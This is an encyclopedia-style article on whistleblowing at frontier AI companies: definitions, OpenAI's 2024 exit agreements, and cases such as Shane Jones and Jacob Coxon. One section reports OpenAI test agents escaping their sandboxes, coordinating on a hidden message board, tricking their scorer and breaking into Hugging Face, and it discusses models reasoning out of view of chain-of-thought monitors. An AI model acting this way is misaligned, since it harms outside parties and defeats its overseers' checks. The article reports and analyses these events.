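# Whistleblowers at AI companies and how employers answer safety allegations

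## Why staff warnings matter at AI companies, and what restrains them

Whistleblowing at AI companies is when people who work there disclose information about wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it. These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Two disputes at OpenAI brought the subject wide attention. The first, in 2024, was over exit agreements that tied departing employees' shares to a promise not to criticise the company. The second was over its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

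### What insiders know

An AI company knows things about its models that outsiders usually cannot check, such as what a model could do before its release, how often the safeguards failed and what went wrong in testing. Most of what the public learns about this comes from the companies' own publications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, called the most influential developers extremely opaque on critical topics. It relied on the 2024 edition of an index that scores companies on how much they publish, in which developers earned an average of 47% of the available points for describing their models' risks and 31% for describing what they do about them.

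Companies have since disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 2023 average of 37. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index suggests that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a very good one.

AI companies must disclose some safety information. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and issue a report on each new frontier model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must also notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. But these incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill's digest, which CalMatters hosts. Officials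 may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that the public or regulators would probably learn only from employees whether a company really applies its voluntary safety standards. The article adds that models that a company uses internally but has not released could pose serious dangers. "Only" is a little too strong, since a company can also invite outsiders to look, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 after its models attacked another company.

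### The Hugging Face attack and the METR inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in a software service that those computers could reach, got onto the internet, traded notes on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed its involvement the next day. It then admitted three investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of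 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the terms. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total, and their remit covered a single week. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research computers.

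Much of the evidence came from the agents' written reasoning. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works and look for cheating or deceit. This helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier models at thinking without writing anything down. OpenAI had not switched on such monitors for the July tests. It later concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

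The episode also shows how unevenly knowledge can spread inside a company. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, as well as forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. For those six weeks, a few employees had information that might have prevented the attack if it had reached someone with the authority to stop the tests.

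### Whom an employee can tell

The possible recipients of a warning differ in how well they understand the technical background and in what they can make the company do.

- A manager knows the context and can often fix the problem directly, for instance by delaying a launch or ordering another test. For this reason OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) steers safety concerns towards ordinary working discussions first.
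- An internal hotline serves people who are uneasy about going to their manager. OpenAI's accepts anonymous reports. Its compliance team then asks whether the right people took the decision with enough information, and it can send the matter up to senior leaders or to a committee of the board. The policy makes clear that this review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation.
- The board of directors can overrule executives, but it depends on them for much of what it knows. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team of auditors inside the company who answer to the board instead of to management and who could also receive whistleblowers' reports.
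- An outside evaluator can compare a company's claims with its records and publish the result. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It has no power to demand access.
- A regulator can investigate and seek penalties. Employees in California can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
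- A legislator can question a company in public, hold hearings and change the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for details of the company's whistleblower protections, in order to judge whether the federal government should step in.
- A journalist can check the story with other sources, publish it and keep the informant's name secret. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Wylie risked a lawsuit for breaking nondisclosure agreements, and federal inquiries followed.
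- The public hears at once through an open letter or a social media post, but nobody has to act on it. In 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published such a letter, calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

People tend to work outwards through these recipients. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers in industries such as energy and intelligence. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article describes the same pattern among their own sources, most of whom had raised the matter informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel before contacting the press. The concern behind a public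 accusation has therefore often been raised inside the company first, so it is worth asking how the company responded.

### What restrains employees

Contracts are the most direct restraint. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to share the company's non-public information, which a useful warning nearly always contains. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that employees may fear breaching their contracts by talking to external reviewers, even when the company itself arranged the review, and recommends that management spell out what the agreements cover. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism of the company based entirely on public facts.

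Besides their contracts, employees have financial reasons to stay silent. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity (company shares or similar rights they had already earned), but has since dropped that policy. Equity can discourage warnings even without such a requirement. Employees who lose their jobs also lose the shares they haven't yet earned, and everyone who holds shares, including colleagues whose support a whistleblower might need, gains when a model ships on time.

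Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, which in the United States means the employer can dismiss them at any moment for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Dismissal is a greater risk for foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on the employer's sponsorship, because they may have to leave the country as well as lose their salary. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States offer international AI whistleblowers S visas, a category meant for people who help the authorities with investigations. A dismissed researcher may also struggle to find another job, because few companies train frontier models and all of them may be wary of someone with a reputation for leaking.

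The size of the personal risk is uncertain. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% saw their career prospects harmed; the ranges reflect cases with missing information. The sample is drawn from famous cases in which the report eventually got through, so ordinary reports may go better. None of the cases is more recent than 2020. The sample also includes only people who spoke up, so it can't be used to estimate how many others kept quiet.

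Some evidence on the majority of employees who stay silent comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders. Its *Call on AI Companies* reports, based on interviews, that many current and former employees of frontier companies do not know, understand or trust the internal reporting systems. The group campaigns for better systems and gives no count, so its report is reason to suspect a problem but does not show how large it is.

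### What employers may reasonably protect

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private, most obviously trade secrets. A training method can cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and executives fear that broad whistleblower protections would let staff release such secrets at will. According to The Information, this concern led both OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against bills with whistleblower provisions. Anthropic did, however, publicly support SB 53.

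The same fact about a model can be both a trade secret and a safety concern. Astra's design, for example, lets the model do more computation before it writes each piece of its reasoning. According to Understanding AI, this seems to make the model both more capable, which would interest any competitor, and harder to monitor, which worries safety researchers. An employee could hardly explain the monitoring problem without revealing what makes the model more capable. One answer is to limit who hears the warning. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in an Indian Express article that outside experts already inspect nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

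Companies also have reason to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a clear priority and mention measures such as access controls and the detection of insider threats. These measures are sensible, but they also make it easier to identify an employee who has collected documents for a regulator, and the early stages of a theft and of a disclosure may look much alike from the outside. OpenAI's policy classes taking documents out of its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law", so employees must work out in advance what the law protects.

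Companies also need employees to argue freely. Engineers who expect their half-formed objections to appear in a newspaper will put fewer of them in writing, and safety decisions will suffer. In its policy, OpenAI promises to protect internal disagreement made in good faith. It also asks employees who lose an argument to consider whether the decision rested on good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, according to the policy, disagreement alone does not mean anything has gone wrong.

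## What separates a whistleblower from an employee who raises concerns

Most academic writing on whistleblowing, like OpenAI's policy, distinguishes disagreement from wrongdoing. An employee who tells colleagues they think a model is launching too early is raising concerns, while one who tells a regulator that the company skipped a test it had promised to run is blowing the whistle. Many real cases fall between the two, and scholars disagree about how to classify them.

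### A broad definition and a narrow one

Most researchers start from a definition that Near and Miceli, two American management scholars, published in 1985. *Organizational Dissidence* describes whistleblowers as current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employer controls to someone who might be able to do something about them.

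Near and Miceli take their meaning of "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber. A practice is illegitimate when it goes beyond the authority that members of the organisation and society accept the organisation has. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and this stopped being legitimate when employees refused to accept the rule. A practice can therefore be wrongful without being illegal, and people inside the same company can disagree about whether a practice is wrongful. But an employee who only suggests improvements to something the company is entitled to do is not a whistleblower. Neither is someone with the authority to stop the practice, such as a chief executive who cancels a dangerous launch.

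Near and Miceli count internal reports as whistleblowing. They reason that a complaint to anyone beyond the immediate supervisor bypasses the chain of command and so challenges how the organisation runs, even if no outsider hears of it. They acknowledge that several earlier scholars counted only external reports. Nobody had yet studied whether internal and external reports work differently, and a definition that excluded either kind would have made the comparison impossible.

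In *Whistleblowing*, Jubb (1999) argues for a narrower definition with six elements: an act of disclosure, a person who makes it, a subject, a target, a recipient and an outcome. The disclosure must be deliberate and non-obligatory, and it must get onto the public record. The person must have, or have had, privileged access to the organisation's information. The subject is non-trivial illegality or other wrongdoing, whether actual, suspected or anticipated, that the target organisation controls. The recipient must be an outside body that could put the wrongdoing right.

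For Jubb, the external recipient matters because reporting outside the company forces employees to betray one of two loyalties. They owe their employer confidentiality, since the information belongs to the employer, but they also owe something to the people the wrongdoing could hurt. On this view, a report to a manager or a company hotline involves no such dilemma because it breaks no confidence.

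If an OpenAI employee used the company's anonymous hotline to report that a team had falsified a safety test, Near and Miceli would call it whistleblowing, but Jubb would not unless the employee later told someone outside the company. *Internal Reporting*, a guide from the business-ethics group Ethical Systems, also distinguishes such reports from whistleblowing, calling them "internal reporting". It warns that when organisations punish them, bad practices usually get worse until somebody contacts the press or a government agency.

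The broad definition is more useful for AI companies. A board or a senior manager can often stop a dangerous test faster than any regulator, and an employee who goes over a manager's head may lose their job whether they report inside or outside the company. Jubb's distinction still matters for deciding whether the employee has broken a promise of confidentiality.

### Dissent, voice, leaks and resignations

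Organisational dissent is any expressed disagreement with what an employer does. Whistleblowing is one form, which Near and Miceli compare to civil disobedience. Most dissent is much milder, such as an engineer objecting in a meeting to a launch date.

Employee voice is broader still. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can use "voice", by trying to change it, or "exit", by leaving. Voice includes complaints and ordinary suggestions as well as accusations. A safety team that asks for more computing power is using its voice without accusing anyone.

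Resigning in protest, on its own, shows outsiders only that an employee was unhappy enough to leave. If the former employee then reveals what the company concealed, they are also a whistleblower, because both definitions cover former employees. Explaining that the company has the wrong priorities is still only raising concerns, however many people hear about it.

Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the content or motive. An employee who sends a reporter the launch date of a new model has leaked but exposed no wrongdoing. The UK Government, replying to a parliamentary committee, strongly condemned civil servants who leak for political purposes or personal gain. The committee had concluded that a civil servant could, in exceptional circumstances, be justified in leaking material to expose serious wrongdoing, as a last resort after the proper channels had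 failed. An act can therefore be both a leak and whistleblowing, and much of the argument between companies and dismissed employees is about which description should count.

### Five tests, and where scholars disagree

The definitions have five tests in common, though scholars interpret each of them differently.

*Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* argues that counting only members of an organisation is too restrictive, because customers, suppliers, consultants and external auditors also see wrongdoing. Its example is customers in Indonesia who report food fraud to a consumer protection agency online. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a 2026 review, reports a similar criticism, that the usual definition assumes an employer and an employee. AI companies rely on many people who are not employees, including contractors who rate a model's answers and outside experts who test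 it before release. It therefore makes sense to ask what access a person had, regardless of who paid them. A contractor who tests an unreleased model knows things the public does not and can lose the contract for revealing them, whereas someone who gets a dangerous answer out of a public chatbot has no special access and no employer who might retaliate.

Whistleblowers disclose information rather than opinion. "The company launched the model before finishing the tests its own policy requires" is a factual claim that someone with the records could check, while "The company is reckless" is a judgement. Some scholars also require the facts to be secret. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a definition that covers only "non-public information" that a current or former member releases voluntarily, as a moral protest and outside the normal channels.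 The chapter also lists a document, usually evidence of serious misconduct, among the elements of whistleblowing. Near and Miceli have no such requirement. Information and opinion are hard to separate in practice because opinions can themselves be information. Outsiders would learn something from hearing that most of a company's safety team privately expects the safeguards to fail, even if the team turned out to be wrong.

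*Wrongdoing or danger rather than disagreement.* This test causes the most trouble at AI companies, where a dangerous decision may break no law. Definitions from other fields often include danger. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International's definition covers corrupt, illegal and "hazardous activities", according to *Whistleblowing in financial practice*. Another recent review, *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, notes that whistleblowing laws count risks to patient safety as wrongdoing. A sensible limit is to require that the danger comes from something specific that the company is doing or failing to do, and that the recipient may not know about. Without that limit, every argument about the risks of AI would count as whistleblowing, including public warnings from the companies' own executives.

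*A recipient able to act.* Scholars also disagree about whether an employee who uses approved channels counts as a whistleblower. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a teaching resource, allows internal recipients but requires the whistleblower to contact someone they are "not authorized to contact". Under that definition, an unauthorised approach to the board would be whistleblowing, but a report to the company's own hotline would not. This is fairly close to the everyday sense of the word, but it oddly means that a company could reduce its number of whistleblowers just by authorising more channels. Employees have their own reasons to care who receives a report. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of 12,000 randomly chosen US federal employees, of whom about 65% took part. When asked for the two most important factors in deciding whether to make a report, about 80% of participants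 chose the likelihood that it would achieve something, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation.

Whistleblowing is a deliberate act, so someone who sends a confidential file to the wrong address by mistake has not blown the whistle. It is harder to say whether people whose job includes reporting problems make a free choice to report them. Jubb excludes disclosures that a person is obliged to make. Near and Miceli include them, and give the example of an auditor at the US Defense Department who reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts and then alleged that the department had transferred him against his will. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, trace the disagreement to two views of what whistleblowing is for. One treats it as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, and the other as an ordinary duty by which members of an organisation answer to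 one another and correct its mistakes. Ceva and Bocchiola think a full account needs both views.

De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, also requires that the person act wholly or mainly in the public interest, disclose openly and suffer as a result. Jubb sets no condition on motive, which seems right, since a resentful employee can report a real danger and a conscientious one can be mistaken. The requirement to suffer is stranger, because it means that an employee who is thanked for reporting a problem, and not punished, doesn't count as a whistleblower.

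### Applying the tests to hard cases

In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He found that it could produce violent and sexualised images that seemed to break Microsoft's principles. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the tool. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In March 2024 he wrote to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said he had urged Microsoft for three months to remove the tool from public use until it had better safeguards, and that the company had declined.

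Any user could have discovered those images, but Jones also disclosed that Microsoft had known about them for months and had kept offering the tool to the public. This makes him a whistleblower under either definition. His case is unusually clear because he told the regulator what the product did, whom he had warned and what he wanted changed.

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, and testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outsiders had no way of knowing this, but an investigator could check it against the company's records. He also predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, could plausibly arrive in as little as three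 years. This was an expert's forecast, and people who had never worked at OpenAI could have given the senators similar ones. A witness can be a whistleblower on one point and a commentator on another, so it is better to apply the tests to each claim than to the person.

The table below applies the tests to Jones, Saunders and four other cases, including that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about human extinction.

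| Case | Insider? | Information? | Wrongdoing or danger? | Recipient able to act? | Deliberate choice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones's letter | Yes | Yes: Microsoft knew of the problem and kept the tool available | Yes: harmful images | Yes: regulator and board | Yes: the testing was not his job | Whistleblower on both definitions |
| William Saunders's testimony | Yes, formerly | Yes on security; no on forecasts | Yes: models at risk of theft | Yes: legislators | Yes | Whistleblower on security |
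| Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony | Yes, formerly | Little: mostly what colleagues say in private | Danger, but no specific misconduct at Anthropic | The public, then a city council | Yes | Mainly raising concerns |
| Anonymous sources for a news story | Yes, if the journalist has checked | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Indirectly, through publication | Yes | Whistleblower or merely a leaker, depending on the content |
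| Petition signer | Usually | Usually nothing new | Often a disagreement over policy | Often: managers or legislators | Yes | Usually raising concerns |
| Safety researcher reporting a finding as part of the job | Yes | Yes | Depends on the finding | Yes: usually a manager | Disputed | Not a whistleblower for Jubb; possibly one for Near and Miceli |

An anonymous source can still be a whistleblower. Near and Miceli mention Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, as an example. More recently, a British employment tribunal accepted a civil servant's anonymous interview with the BBC programme *Newsnight* as a qualifying disclosure, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media*. Readers, however, have to trust the journalist's judgement that the source was in a position to know. One source for an article may be a whistleblower and another not, if the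 first describes a failed safety test that managers concealed and the second passes on gossip about who is about to quit.

A petition usually has the opposite weakness, since readers may know who signed it but learn no new facts. De Maria treats whistleblowing as something a person does alone and protest as something people do together, but he stresses that the same people do both, writing that "Monday's whistleblower may be Tuesday's petitioner". He concedes that the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. The number of people involved is probably a poor guide to whether an act is whistleblowing. If fifty engineers signed a statement that their company had skipped a particular safety test, they would all be disclosing information, and it would be odd not to call them whistleblowers because they acted together.

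Safety researchers are the most important case for AI companies, which employ them to find out what is wrong with their models. The researchers' warnings are duty speech, meaning warnings given as part of the job, and the law may treat them differently from other reports. A researcher who reports a routine finding that a model can deceive its users has not accused the company of anything, but one who reports managers for suppressing that finding is making an accusation.

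De Maria describes how Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, discovered fraud and mismanagement there in 1998. Van Buitenen first used the official channels. After becoming disillusioned with them, he sent the leader of the Greens in the European Parliament a 34-page letter with 600 pages of supporting documents. Jubb might not count the earlier reports as whistleblowing because they were part of van Buitenen's job, but the letter went beyond it.

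### Why the press calls Coxon a whistleblower

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. On September 8, 2026, after four months there, he announced his resignation on X. In the post, translated in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's article *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly by racing towards AI that can improve itself. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which became the post's most widely shared line.

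The next day, Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview whose full headline called Coxon a whistleblower. Mills reported that the post had been viewed more than 115 million times. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

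Coxon rejects the whistleblower label. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that both his supporters and his critics have used it, but that he believes he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he told councillors humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he also said nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. The headline of AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) still calls him a whistleblower,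 without naming him.

Coxon is probably called a whistleblower partly because he resembles one in everything except what he disclosed. He had worked inside two leading companies, he spoke of mortal danger, and he gave something up to do it. According to Mills, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. The word also fits easily into a headline, and readers understand at once from it that the speaker has inside knowledge of the company.

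The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon means what he says and was not talking up the technology to raise the value of his Anthropic shares. But it is not evidence of hidden facts, and his forecast could still be wrong.

A better argument for the label is that part of the post was a factual claim. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. He also compared his two employers, writing that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If leaders are telling the public less than they believe about a mortal danger, the public would want to know, and only an insider could reveal it.

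The claim still gives an investigator little to check, because the post named no executive and described no particular conversation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also warned publicly about uncontrolled AI many times. Coxon is therefore best described as a well-placed person raising concerns. His experience makes him a useful witness to what his colleagues think, but his prediction about extinction has to be judged on its arguments. He testified to a council that can pass laws, but that did not turn the prediction into a disclosure.

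### The complaint that the "Right to Warn" letter lacked details

The technology newsletter Platformer had already criticised the gap between alarm and evidence in June 2024, after eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, its article on the letter, predicted that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the letter's organisers. Kokotajlo said that, in the view of some employees, Microsoft had added a new and insufficiently tested version of GPT-4 to Bing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their general fears to their own companies' products and decisions.

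The signatories said in the letter, as Platformer reported, that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, but they could have said the same if they had nothing more to reveal. A researcher with proof of a serious failure and one with only a bad feeling could both have signed the letter in good faith.

Later events gave the signatories some support. Microsoft soon reversed its denial and confirmed that early tests of Bing had used a version of GPT-4 without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Saunders, who had also signed the letter, gave the Senate his account of OpenAI's security weaknesses three months later. So at least two of the thirteen had something specific to say. Platformer's criticism was still useful, because the claim about Bing was specific enough for Microsoft to deny and then have to confirm, unlike the general accusation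 of recklessness.

Platformer argued that if employees of AI companies see serious risks, they need to be able to discuss them openly. The signatories asked for much the same thing. Their letter was mainly a petition for the right to blow the whistle, so it is a little unfair to judge it as a failed exposé.

### What depends on the label

The most concrete consequence of the distinction is legal. The UK Government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* explains that workers who blow the whistle are entitled to protection from dismissal and other harm, and can take their employer to a tribunal. But a worker must meet the legal definition to qualify, even if headlines call them a whistleblower. Linklaters warns that workers who go to the media often struggle to get protection, particularly if the employer has already taken their concerns seriously.

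The definition may also come to affect who gets paid. One bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after someone reports a violation. A letter like Jones's, which described a particular product and what the company had failed to do about it, might lead to such a fine. Coxon's warning identified no violation, so Coxon would probably receive nothing.

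The label "whistleblower" also affects whom the public believes. Near and Miceli open their article with an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to fix flaws in a nuclear power plant. Some people attribute the allegation to resentment, some think the flaws are mere technicalities, and others want a full investigation. Calling the employee a whistleblower encourages the last response because the word implies that there is something to find. When the press uses the word for someone who makes a forecast, readers may expect revelations and feel misled when none appear, which could make them more sceptical of the next person who has documents.

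An employer has to decide whether it may treat the act as misconduct. Near and Miceli argue against classing whistleblowing with theft and embezzlement, which are meant to harm the organisation. Companies often still see it as a breach of confidentiality, and the words used to describe the act can determine which rule applies. At the New York hearing, councillors asked about OpenAI's dismissal of researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. According to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Morgan Dwyer, the company's head of policy development and operations, replied that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason. She added that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation towards employees who "report safety concerns". A company could honestly have such policies and still dismiss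 someone for "sharing information", even if the same conversation could also be described as reporting a safety concern.

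## What AI companies allow their staff to say, and to whom

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to either agree not to criticise the company or give up shares they had already earned. The resulting dispute made OpenAI rewrite its exit contracts, and within weeks a group of insiders proposed rules for the whole industry.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on May 17, 2024, revealed that OpenAI's exit document contained confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Piper noted that confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that putting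 vested equity at risk is not.

The secrecy clause helped to hide the arrangement, since the people who knew the terms best had promised not to mention them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, did not sign. In a public statement that June, he wrote that the paperwork and the company's messages had made it clear he would lose his vested equity within 60 days unless he signed. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision. According to Lawrence Lessig, his pro bono lawyer, OpenAI later restored the equity.

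OpenAI first responded to Piper's article by saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman apologised on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling it, which he said should never have been there. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been embarrassed running the company, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message later leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it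 about a month before his message, and that the delay was his fault.

Within days Vox had obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and could show who had signed what:

- Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter. It told employees with vested equity that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the confidentiality and non-disparagement agreement.
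- Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages employees' equity, on April 10, 2023. Under those documents, OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who didn't sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero and decide who was allowed to sell.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read every clause. Some former employees drew a harsher conclusion. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The declaration supported Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

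The documents also showed how hard OpenAI had pressed people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative refused. When another declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be unable to sell it. This was nearly as serious, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange and employees can usually sell them only in "tender offers", which the company organises. Altman could therefore truthfully say that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, even though some former employees had reason to fear that theirs would be worthless.

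Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who drafts such contracts told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that most of what OpenAI did was standard practice and that employees should consult a lawyer before signing anything, but considered the seven-day deadline unacceptable. *OpenAI fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) also notes that Lightcap signed documents with the old language as late as April 29, after OpenAI says it had found the problem.

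### What OpenAI changed

On May 22 OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the old ones, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. It also told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

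The change was real, but some former employees still hesitated to speak, partly because of the wording of OpenAI's letters. Some of them said that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email that released him from the promise not to criticise OpenAI but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask for permission to say that he was free to speak.

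Control over share sales was a larger worry. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. The statement did not cover how much they could sell. CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares and current employees up to $10 million. A limit on every former employee is not retaliation against critics, but it does show how much control the company still had over share sales.

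The dispute then reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter dated July 1, 2024, written on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, who had also filed a formal complaint. They asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that they alleged OpenAI's contracts could have penalised employees for going to federal regulators and made them give up the payments federal law offers whistleblowers.

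If true, this was worse than a ban on public criticism, because a regulator, unlike a newspaper, can compel a company to hand over its records. Senator Charles Grassley obtained the letter to the SEC and wrote to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) expressed concern that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish anyone for making. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reports that in the same month Altman confirmed the removal of the non-disparagement terms and wrote that he wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns.

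### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

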